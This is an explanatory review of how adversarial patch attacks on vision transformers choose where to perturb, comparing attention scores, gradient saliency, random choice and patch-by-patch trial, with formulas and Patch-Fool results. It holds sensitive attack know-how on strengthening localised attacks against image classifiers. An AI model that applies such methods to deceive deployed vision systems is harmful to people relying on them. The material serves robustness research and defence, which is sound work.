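# Choosing which patches to perturb in attacks on vision transformers: attention scores compared with gradients and random selection

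## Vision transformers, localised attacks and the choice of where to perturb

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and uses self-attention to combine information across them before classifying the image. An attacker who can alter only a few patches can often still change the classification, and the damage depends partly on which patches the attacker picks. Several attack methods pick the patches that receive the most attention. The network already computes attention scores, so ranking patches by them takes little extra computation, and a patch that supplies information to many others seems like a good place to introduce an error. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works better than picking patches by gradients or at random.

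### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the ViT by changing as little as possible in the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had designed for machine translation. The ViT takes in a sequence of image patches instead of a sequence of words. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, yields N = HW/P² patches. Usually, a 224 by 224 image is cut into 16-pixel patches, which gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

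Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, so 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, the token. The model then adds a position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, because the later steps would otherwise ignore the order of the patches. It also includes a class token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, the classifier predicts the label from this token alone. Touvron, Cord and colleagues point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) that this design forces self-attention to spread information between the patch tokens and the class token.

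The same design explains why an attacker would naturally look at attention. Altered pixels change some of the 196 patch tokens, but the prediction depends on the 197th. Attention is the only step that mixes tokens, so a change to a patch can affect the output only through attention.

### How attention works

In every layer, learned linear maps compute three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key measures how well the two match. A softmax function converts all the matches for one query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

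$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. They suspected that large ones push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

The softmax produces a table of weights with 197 rows and 197 columns. Row i contains the weights from token i to every token, which sum to 1. Column j contains the weights from every token to token j. The column sums can differ, but they average 1, and ranking tokens by attention received means ranking them by these sums.

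Each layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own linear maps, and joins their outputs. A small network then processes each token separately. The DeiT models, a family of ViTs that Touvron and colleagues trained on the ImageNet photo collection alone, all have 12 layers. Each layer has 3 heads in the smallest version (DeiT-Ti), 6 in DeiT-S and 12 in DeiT-B. One image passed through DeiT-S therefore produces 72 tables, which together contain about 2.8 million attention weights. Ranking 196 patches "by attention" requires reducing these weights to 196 numbers, which can be done in more than one way.

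After one layer, a token already contains information from other patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already cover most of the image while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth. A high attention score in a late layer therefore applies to a mixture of information from many patches, and only loosely to the pixels at that token's grid position.

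The other caution is that an attention weight measures the share of one value vector in a sum for the current image, not how much the model's error would change if the pixels were different. A gradient does measure that, but only for very small changes to the pixels.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the search for such examples its standard form, in which the attacker fixes a set of allowed changes and finds the one that maximises the model's loss (its numerical measure of error on the true label).

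The most common allowed set is the L-infinity limit, under which no pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount ε. At ε = 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may go up or down by at most 8. The standard way to search inside this limit is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y the true label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. Each step computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the allowed set. (The name says descent because the attack descends on the negative loss.)

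PGD is dependable at optimising the content of a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Those were small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attack could change every pixel, so the result applies to a single region of a large photograph only by analogy. Still, it suggests that finding the content of a perturbation is more tractable than choosing the region. The choice of region is discrete, so PGD has no gradient to follow from one set of patches to another.

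An adversarial patch attack restricts which pixels the attacker can change, rather than how much each can change, as an L-infinity limit does. The attacker may set the pixels inside a small region to anything, while the rest of the image stays unaltered, as *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, specifies. Brown (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made visible patches that could be printed, placed anywhere in a classifier's field of view and used to force a chosen label. PGD can be used for patches without modification because, as Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) note in *Give Me Your Attention*, full freedom over pixel values between 0 and 1 is equivalent to an L-infinity limit of 0.5 around mid-grey.

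An adversarial patch need not coincide with a patch of the ViT grid. A 16-pixel adversarial patch changes one token at the input if it lines up with the grid, but four if it is shifted a few pixels both sideways and down.

An attack's budget limits how many patches it can change, how much it can change each pixel, how many optimisation steps it can take and how many times it can query the model. These limits can affect a result more than anything else. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested *Patch-Fool*, an attack that ranks patches by attention, on DeiT-S. The model still classified 66.83% of images correctly when the attack could change one patch by up to 8/255 per pixel, but only 6.25% when there was no limit per pixel. The number of steps matters too. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) attacked a network that they had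 trained to resist randomly placed patches. Its error rate was 16.4% after 10 optimisation steps and 57.2% after 1,000.

### Where to perturb and what to put there

A localised attack involves two decisions, and one formula can hold both. Let S be a set of at most k patches, let the mask m_S equal 1 on the pixels of those patches and 0 elsewhere, and let δ be the new content. The attacker wants

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\;\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f((1-m_S)\odot x+m_S\odot\delta),\,y\big)$$

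where f is the model and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The outer maximum is over location and the inner one over content. An L-infinity limit, if the attack has one, restricts δ.

Rao and colleagues state the objective in nearly this form, for one square near the border of the image. At each step they try moving the square a few pixels in each of four directions and keep the move that raises the loss most. This requires four extra passes through the network per step, and it finds a better location near the starting point, which may not be the best location overall. Fu and colleagues write the objective for a single ViT patch and choose its location first, then its content. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the location in advance and optimise only the content, but they note that any method for choosing the location could be combined with theirs.

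An attacker can also avoid choosing a location by training one patch to work anywhere in the image. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes the objective for Brown's patch as an average over random locations and transformations such as rotation and scaling. Researchers use similar training for attacks that must still work when captured by a camera. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic adversarial patches, reports random rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes between 25% and 125% of the original during optimisation. A patch trained this way is less closely fitted to any one location.

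The best position for an adversarial patch and the best pattern to put in it depend on each other. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied this on 1,000 face images. When they fixed the location and optimised the pattern, it came to resemble the part of the face it covered. For example, a patch near an eye came to look something like an eye of a different shape. They then tried finished patterns at every permitted position. The successful positions clustered around the original one, and the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as the pattern moved away.

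The value of a location is the loss an attacker can reach there after optimising content for it. A selection rule that uses only the clean image has to estimate this value before any content exists, and attention and gradients are both such estimates. Faces have an unusually fixed layout, so the coupling between location and content may be weaker in ordinary photographs, but the rule still has to make the same kind of estimate.

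### Why attackers do not try every location

The obvious alternative to estimating is to run the full attack at every location and keep the best. This takes 196 runs for one grid patch, 19,110 for two, 1,235,780 for three, and 59,626,385 for four.

Fu and colleagues use 250 optimisation steps per run. Touvron and colleagues measured DeiT-S at 940 images per second on a V100 graphics processor. At that speed, ignoring the time needed to compute gradients, testing every choice of one patch would take about 52 seconds per image, and testing every set of four would take about six months.

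Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, but researchers can still test all single-patch locations on a modest number of images. If the patch content is already fixed, they can test far more, because each location needs only one pass through the network and no optimisation. In these cases, they can check a selection rule against the best location. When an attack uses several patches and optimises new content for each set, researchers can in practice only compare selection rules with each other.

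### What the attacker can see

The shortcuts available to an attacker depend on their access to the model. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and grey-box if their knowledge falls in between. Black-box attackers either query the model or prepare the attack on another model, called the surrogate.

| Setting | What the attacker has | Target's gradients | Target's attention scores |
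|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and internal values | Yes | Yes |
| Query-based, with scores | The model's confidence in its answers | Estimates only | No |
| Query-based, labels only | The final label | Estimates only | No |
| Transfer | A surrogate model | Surrogate's only | Surrogate's only, if it is a transformer |

Only a white-box attacker can rank patches by the target model's own attention. Lovisotto and colleagues specify that their white-box attacker can use the outputs of intermediate layers. An attacker with this access can also compute gradients, so attention needs to offer some advantage over gradients to justify its use.

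An attacker who can only query the model can learn how much a patch matters only by changing it and observing the output. NIST reports that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testing each of the 196 patches once would take about a fifth of that number, and testing all 60 million sets of patches would take far more queries than any realistic limit allows.

In the transfer setting, the attacker can read attention scores only from a surrogate model, not from the target. How well the surrogate's information carries over to the target varies a great deal. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks prepared on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture). One widely used method, MI-FGSM, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images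 but a ViT on only 14.5%. A newer method, GRA, reached 46.3% on the same ViT. These attacks altered the whole image, so the results don't directly show where to perturb, but they give a reason to doubt that a patch ranking from one model will suit another.

### Measuring the damage

Studies report the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies.

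Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% when both count the same images, but often they do not. Some studies count success only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the DeiT-S result above, robust accuracy was 66.83% under the 8/255 limit, so the model was wrong on 33.2% of all images. But DeiT-S classifies only 79.8% of ImageNet correctly without an attack, according to Touvron and colleagues. If the sample in the attack experiment was about as hard, the attack caused errors on roughly 16% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The success rate is therefore 33% or 16%, depending on which images are counted. The definition of success can also differ, since a targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error at all.

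Comparing results across papers can mislead even when the papers use the same measure. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks, evaluated them in a common framework and found cases where a published method did not beat established baselines. They trace unfair comparisons to details that readers seldom see. ResNet models with newer versions of the standard weights are harder to fool than those with older versions. Some studies test images at full numerical precision, although a real attack would have to survive being saved as an ordinary image file. Some methods also do better because they use more computation.

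The safest evidence on selection rules therefore comes from a single study that changes only the rule. The budget must also be small enough for a difference to show. If four unrestricted patches reduce the model's accuracy to nearly 0% wherever they are placed, every rule will look equally good, and the study needs to include random selection to show that placement made little difference. With the same model, images and budget, how much more damage does an attacker do by ranking patches by attention than by ranking them by gradients or choosing them at random?

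## How patches are ranked: attention, gradients, chance and trial

Attacks that rank patches by attention compute the score in different ways. Some add up the attention weights in one layer, some use only the class token's attention, and others trace attention back through the whole network. Gradient-based rules also differ. These choices determine which patch ranks first, how much computation the ranking takes and whether the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

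### Attention in a single layer

Fu and colleagues score each token by the attention it receives in one layer. If $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ is the weight from token i to token j in head h of layer l, the score of token j is

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

The attacker has to pick the layer beforehand. Fu and colleagues use the fifth of the 12 by default because tokens in later layers contain a lot of information from other patches. When they varied the layer in an attack on DeiT-B, early layers generally gave stronger attacks than late ones. Among the first six layers, robust accuracy ranged from 21.03% with layer 5 to 23.96% with layer 2.

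Another common score uses only the class token's row of the table. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, take this row from the last layer L and average it over the H heads:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}a_{\mathrm{cls},j}^{(L,h)}$$

The class token's attention row is a suitable score in the last layer because the classifier uses only the class token. The other 196 rows of that layer have no effect on the prediction, so a column sum, which adds up the attention a patch receives from every token, would consist almost entirely of irrelevant weights. In an early layer, most of the information in a patch can still reach the class token later through other patches. A column sum includes those indirect routes, which the class token's row misses.

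### Attention across all layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to follow the indirect routes explicitly. Their method also accounts for residual connections: each layer adds the output of attention to the token's previous vector, so a token keeps much of what it already contained. For each layer they average the attention tables over the heads to get a matrix W, mix it equally with the identity matrix I, and multiply the results:

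$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Each entry of R is the sum, over all paths from one input token to one output token, of the product of the weights along the path. An attacker ranks patches by their entries in the class token's row of R. Computing that row takes one vector-matrix product per layer, or about 466,000 multiplications for a 12-layer model with 197 tokens, which is negligible compared with running the model.

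Some versions of the formula, such as the one in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026), leave out the factor of ½ and use the identity matrix plus the average attention. This doubles every matrix in the product but doesn't change the ranking. Cui and colleagues also point out that rollout ignores the classifier after the last layer. Rollout can describe which patches the class token draws on, but not which class they support.

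All three attention scores have this limitation. They come out the same whatever the true label is and whichever wrong label the attacker wants.

### Gradients, and gradients combined with attention

Gradient saliency does depend on the label, through the loss L. Fu and colleagues define it for a patch as the average absolute gradient over its pixel values. With $P_j$ as the set of 768 pixel values in patch j, the score is

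$$G_j=\frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{p\in P_j}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value of each gradient keeps positive and negative gradients within a patch from cancelling. Both are useful to an attacker, who can raise the loss by increasing some pixel values and decreasing others. A single backward pass, the computation that yields gradients, gives the scores of all 196 patches.

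Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, multiplied gradients by attention in their Self-Attention Gradient Attack. They wanted to fool a defence that picks at random between a ViT and a convolutional network for each input. Perturbations prepared on a large ViT fooled the convolutional network in their ImageNet pair only 26.3% of the time. Their attack therefore blends the gradients of both models at every step:

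$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\alpha_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x^t}+\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x^t}\right)$$

Here k is the convolutional network, v is the ViT, the α terms are weights the attacker chooses, and φ is the ViT's rollout map multiplied by the image, pixel by pixel.

The attack sometimes serves as a model for attention-guided selection, but it changes the whole image and selects no patches. The sign function also limits the attention map's effect. Attention weights are positive and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so φ is never negative, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign. Against a single ViT, the map would therefore leave the update unchanged except at pixels with a value of exactly zero. With two models, the map matters only where their gradients have opposite signs, because it then helps determine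 the sign of the update.

Mahmood and colleagues report success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, higher than those of a basic attack that combined the gradients without the attention map. But the basic attack also lacked the adjustable weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

To rank patches with the same idea, an attacker can keep the magnitudes and multiply each patch's attention score by its gradient saliency. Related methods apply the gradient inside the network. They compute how the score of a chosen class changes with each attention weight, multiply each weight by its gradient, and run rollout on the result. The usual version discards negative gradients. Cui and colleagues compared it with versions that keep them or take absolute values, and found that with absolute values the map could not distinguish one class from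 another. Keeping negative gradients worked well on pictures with objects from two classes but poorly on pictures with objects from one. An attacker therefore needs to define "attention times gradient" as exactly as "attention".

### Chance and trial

Uniform random choice gives every set of k patches the same probability and needs no access to the model. One random draw has a 1 in 196 chance of hitting the best patch. If an attacker can run the full attack at several random locations and keep the best result, ten draws have a 65% chance of including a patch from the top tenth, and 22 draws have a 90% chance. A selection rule therefore has to be compared with a modest number of random restarts as well as with a single random guess.

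The most direct rule is to alter each patch in turn and measure what happens:

$$\Delta_j=L\big(f(x\text{ with patch }j\text{ replaced}),y\big)-L\big(f(x),y\big)$$

This takes 197 runs of the model, one for the original image and one for each patch. With DeiT-S, the runs take about a fifth of a second in total. The attacker needs only the model's output scores.

The result depends on what replaces the patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested this for a ViT with 16-pixel patches, using nine kinds of replacement and 6,000 explanation maps. It used deletion, which removes the pixels rated most important first and tracks how the model's output falls. The ranking of explanation methods changed so much with the replacement that the paper judged deletion unreliable. An attacker faces a similar problem. Blanking a patch measures how much the model needs the information there, but an attack depends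 on how much harm the worst possible content could do. A patch of plain sky may contain nothing the model needs and still be a good place for a misleading pattern.

| Rule | Computation per image | Access needed | Uses the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention received in one layer | One forward pass | Attention weights | No |
| Class-token attention | One forward pass | Attention weights | No |
| Attention rollout | One forward pass and a small product per layer | Attention weights | No |
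| Gradient saliency | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients | Yes |
| Attention times gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Attention weights and gradients | Yes |
| Random choice | None | None | No |
| Altering each patch | 197 forward passes | Output scores | Yes |

Ranking patches by attention rather than gradients saves a white-box attacker little computation. It avoids one backward pass, but optimising the patches' content afterwards takes one at every step.

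### A four-patch example

The following table uses an example image with four patches and a layer with a single head, leaving out the class token. Each row shows one token's attention weights across the four patches.

| | To patch 1 | To patch 2 | To patch 3 | To patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From patch 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| From patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| From patch 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
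| From patch 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Attention received** | **0.8** | **1.8** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

Patch 2 ranks first by a wide margin on attention received. Suppose the average absolute gradients of the four patches are 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03. Under gradient saliency, patch 3 ranks first and patch 2 last. Multiplying each patch's attention score by its gradient gives 0.016, 0.018, 0.040 and 0.018, so patch 3 also ranks first under the combined rule.

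Attention and gradients can rank the patches differently without contradiction. Every other token takes much of its input from patch 2, but slightly changing that patch's pixels barely affects the loss. The other tokens take less from patch 3, but the loss is more sensitive to its pixels.

Mixing in the identity matrix, as rollout does, narrows the gap. The column sums become 0.9, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8. If a second layer has the same attention table, the product of the two matrices has column sums of 0.825, 1.64, 0.855 and 0.68. Patch 2 still ranks first, but patches 1 and 3 are no longer tied, because more of patch 3's information passes through patch 2. An attacker who can perturb two patches would now have a reason to choose patch 3 over patch 1 as the second.

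### When gradient ranking is optimal

If the attacker can change each pixel value only very slightly, choosing patches by gradient is provably the best rule. Write $g_p$ for the gradient of the loss at pixel value p. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{p}g_p\,\delta_p$$

Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker maximises each term separately by moving the pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which adds $\epsilon|g_p|$. The gain from patch j is therefore

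$$\epsilon\sum_{p\in P_j}|g_p|=\epsilon\,|P_j|\,G_j$$

All patches contain the same number of pixel values, so ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the sum. The gains also add up across patches. The best set of k patches is simply the k patches with the highest saliency, with no need to search through millions of combinations. If the patches in the example each have 768 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 1/255 gives a gain of about 0.15 for patch 3 and 0.03 for patch 2. (Values already at black or white can move in only one direction, which slightly lowers the gain for patches that contain many of them.)

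The derivation drops every term beyond the first. The next term grows with the square of ε, so it matters when ε is large. Let D be the difference between two patches' summed absolute gradients, and suppose the neglected terms total at most ½Mε² in size for either patch. The patch with the larger sum is certain to be the better choice if ε < D/M. An attacker can compute D easily but rarely knows M, which depends on how sharply the gradients change as the pixel values change.

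Invented numbers show how the order can flip. Suppose that changing every value in patch 3 by t, each in its best direction, raises the loss by 0.05t − 0.04t² per pixel value, and that the same change to patch 2 raises it by 0.01t + 0.05t². The gradients at t = 0 match the example. At t = 8/255, changing patch 3 raises the loss about four times as much as changing patch 2. The guarantee covers changes up to 0.4. The two patches have equal effects at about 0.44, and at 0.5 patch 2 raises the loss by 0.0175 per pixel value, compared with 0.0150 for patch 3.

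A free patch attack allows large changes to each patch, but the gradient on the clean image only describes the effect of small ones. The gains from individual patches also no longer add up, because two heavily altered patches can reinforce or duplicate each other's effect. The best pair may therefore not include the best single patch.

Theory favours ranking patches by gradients when the change to each pixel is tightly limited. Without that limit, neither gradients nor attention scores have a theoretical guarantee. Attention scores, like gradients, are computed on the clean image, and a large change to a patch alters its key and value vectors and therefore the attention it receives. Only experiments can show which method works better in this case.

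### What an attention weight leaves out

Ranking patches by attention uses only the attention weights, not the value vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both in BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two paragraphs received very large attention weights, but its transformed value vectors were short, so it contributed little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

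In the four-patch example, suppose the transformed value vector of patch 2 has length 0.4 and the others have length 1. Multiplying the attention received by these lengths gives 0.8, 0.72, 0.8 and 0.6, so patch 2 no longer ranks first. The results from BERT suggest that such reversals are more likely for tokens the model uses as a neutral place to direct attention than for tokens in general. An attacker could correct for vector length with little extra computation, since the model already computes the value vectors. However, the corrected scores would still apply only to the clean image, and an adversarial patch can make its own value vector longer.

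A single layer's attention weights also leave out what happens before and after that layer. Abnar and Zuidema tested how much this matters with a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank, ranked the words by the effect on the prediction, and compared this ranking with the class token's attention. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. The high correlation in the first layer agrees with Fu and colleagues' preference for early layers.

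This advantage did not carry over to DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model. When Abnar and Zuidema tested it on sentiment classification, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout accounts for residual connections and later attention layers, but it omits value vectors and the small network that processes each token after attention, and it treats all heads as equally important.

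### Does attention track importance?

Researchers in language processing have argued over the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information along, Kendall's rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. This coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

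In a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention combined them, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Each vector in this model stood for a single word, so the higher correlation suggests that mixing information between words, as a ViT does between its tokens in every layer, was a main cause of the weak agreement.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to another of Jain and Wallace's results, that very different attention weights could give almost the same prediction. They argued that these alternative weights were detached from the model that learned the originals, and that several explanations can be valid at once. They also showed that learned weights carry information. When they fed the weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy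 on a 0 to 1 scale) in detecting diabetes from hospital notes was 0.753, against 0.404 with uniform weights. But they found the correlation experiments convincing, and an attacker who ranks patches by attention depends on that correlation.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how this debate came to separate plausibility from faithfulness. An attention map is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Only faithfulness helps an attacker, so a map that neatly outlines a dog may still be a poor guide to which patches to alter.

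*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested patch rankings on vision transformers by setting the 196 patches of each image to zero one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that the ranking places important patches earlier. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.205, while AGCAM, which weights attention by gradients, scored 0.161. Gradient information improved the ranking in this deletion test, but the test used only one kind of replacement, and *Back to the Baseline* found such measurements unstable.

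All these studies judge attention scores by how well they agree with gradients or the effects of deletion. Neither standard measures the loss an attacker could reach with optimised content, so weak agreement is a reason to doubt that attention scores are a good way to choose patches, but it doesn't rule them out.

### High attention on empty background

In some vision transformers, a few patches of plain background receive far more attention than the object in the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced this pattern to a small group of tokens with unusually long vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, 2.37% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens tended to lie on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as uniform background.

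These tokens contained little information about their own patches. A simple classifier recovered a token's position in the grid 22.8% of the time for the unusual tokens and 41.7% for ordinary ones. But they contained a lot of information about the whole image. A classifier given just one of them identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store global information. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the long vectors disappeared.

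Tokens with long vectors do not always receive high attention, or the reverse. Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens in DINOv2-L that dominated the attention map without having unusually long vectors. They also found long vectors in small models, including the small version of DeiT-III, a later training recipe for the DeiT family. An attacker therefore cannot predict from model size alone whether attention scores will have this problem.

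Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed the process through the layers of DINOv2-L on 100 photographs, looking at background patches that received more class-token attention in the last layer than any patch of the object. These patches first took in large amounts of information from the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their vectors became much longer from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. In the last layer they received 28.6% of its attention. When Ma and colleagues stopped patches from taking in information from the class token, that share fell to 11.5%. A high starting share was expected because they had selected the patches for high attention, but the fall shows that information from the class token helps cause it. *Vision Transformers Don't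 Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons that write large values into these tokens.

An attacker who changes the pixels under a storage token may achieve little if the token's contents come mostly from elsewhere in the image. But if the change corrupts the stored information, the error could spread widely, because the class token relies on that information.

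Two studies give qualified support to the first possibility. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) ranked the patches of a ViT-B/16 by how similar their final vectors were to the class token's. The most similar patches were mostly background. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, whereas masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. However, similarity is a different score from attention, and a masked patch contains no misleading pattern, unlike an attacked one. Shi and colleagues also found that registers removed the long vectors without moving the highest similarity scores onto the object.

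In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) removed the five most active features from the longest token vectors in layer 8 of DINOv2-small, and the model's final representation changed by only 0.31%. But Darcet and colleagues had found the unusual tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Varma and colleagues took the longest 2.37% of vectors in a small model, so they may have selected tokens that were not storing global information.

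The problem probably affects class-token attention in the last layer most, because storage tokens attract the most attention there. In the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the concentration appears about three quarters of the way through the network. An attack that ranks patches by attention in the fifth layer of a 12-layer DeiT, less than halfway through, may therefore avoid most of the effect, although the layer where it begins could differ between models.

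## Patch-Fool: attention, gradients and random choice compared

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of these rules in their work on Patch-Fool. They attacked the same vision transformers with the same budget, changing only whether they chose patches by attention received, by gradient saliency or at random. With a single patch, attention gave the strongest attack on all three models. But its lead over random choice was at most 2.64 percentage points, nearly disappeared once the attacker could alter three patches, and depended on which layer supplied the scores.

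### How the test worked

Patch-Fool runs the unaltered image through the model once, ranks the patches by the attention they receive in layer 5 and picks the highest. An attacker who can alter several patches takes the top few from this ranking, without recomputing the scores after altering the first patch. The patch locations then stay fixed while 250 optimisation steps change the pixels inside them, with no limit on how much each pixel can change.

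The full attack also uses a loss designed to increase attention to the altered patch. Fu and colleagues left this loss out when they compared selection rules, because it might have favoured patches that already received a lot of attention. They used only the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label.

Patch-Fool attacked three DeiT models and three ResNets on 2,500 images drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set. ResNets are convolutional and have no attention scores, so the comparison for them covers only gradients and random choice. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and lower figures mean stronger attacks.

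| Model | Random, 1 patch | Gradient, 1 patch | Attention, 1 patch | Random, 2 patches | Gradient, 2 patches | Attention, 2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – | 2.84 | 2.60 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – | 9.66 | 6.65 | – |
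| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – | 10.42 | 7.41 | – |

Nearly all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 2,496 rather than 2,500. The software probably dropped the last four images when it split the sample into equal batches. If the total was 2,496, DeiT-B still classified 618 images correctly when the attacker chose one patch at random, and 552 when the attacker chose it by attention.

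### Random choice comes close

Choosing patches by attention strengthens the attack somewhat on every DeiT model, but most of the drop in accuracy comes from rewriting any patch at all. On DeiT-S, rewriting one randomly chosen patch cuts accuracy from about 80% to 7.41%, and choosing the patch by attention lowers it by another 1.16 points. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is already effective against DeiT models.

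The optimisation may explain why. Its 250 steps can tailor the pattern to whichever patch the attacker picked, so a mediocre location weakens the attack less than it would with a ready-made pattern. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues optimised a pattern for the centre patch of each image, then moved it to every other position and averaged the results over 128 images. The pattern did noticeable damage in neighbouring positions and much less further away. Wei and colleagues had found the same dependence on position in face recognition, and here it appears in ordinary photographs.

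Gradient saliency did worse than random choice on the two smaller DeiT models and about the same on DeiT-B. On DeiT-S it left 292 images correctly classified, compared with 185 for random choice. The theoretical case for gradients covers only small pixel changes, and these attacks had no such limit. That cannot fully explain the result, because the ResNet attacks were equally unrestricted and gradients beat random choice there by 7.6 to 9.5 points. A convolutional network processes each region mainly alongside its neighbours, so the gradient on the clean image may be a better guide to where a large change will do damage. In a ViT, even a patch with a small gradient can affect how the model processes the whole image once its contents change. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

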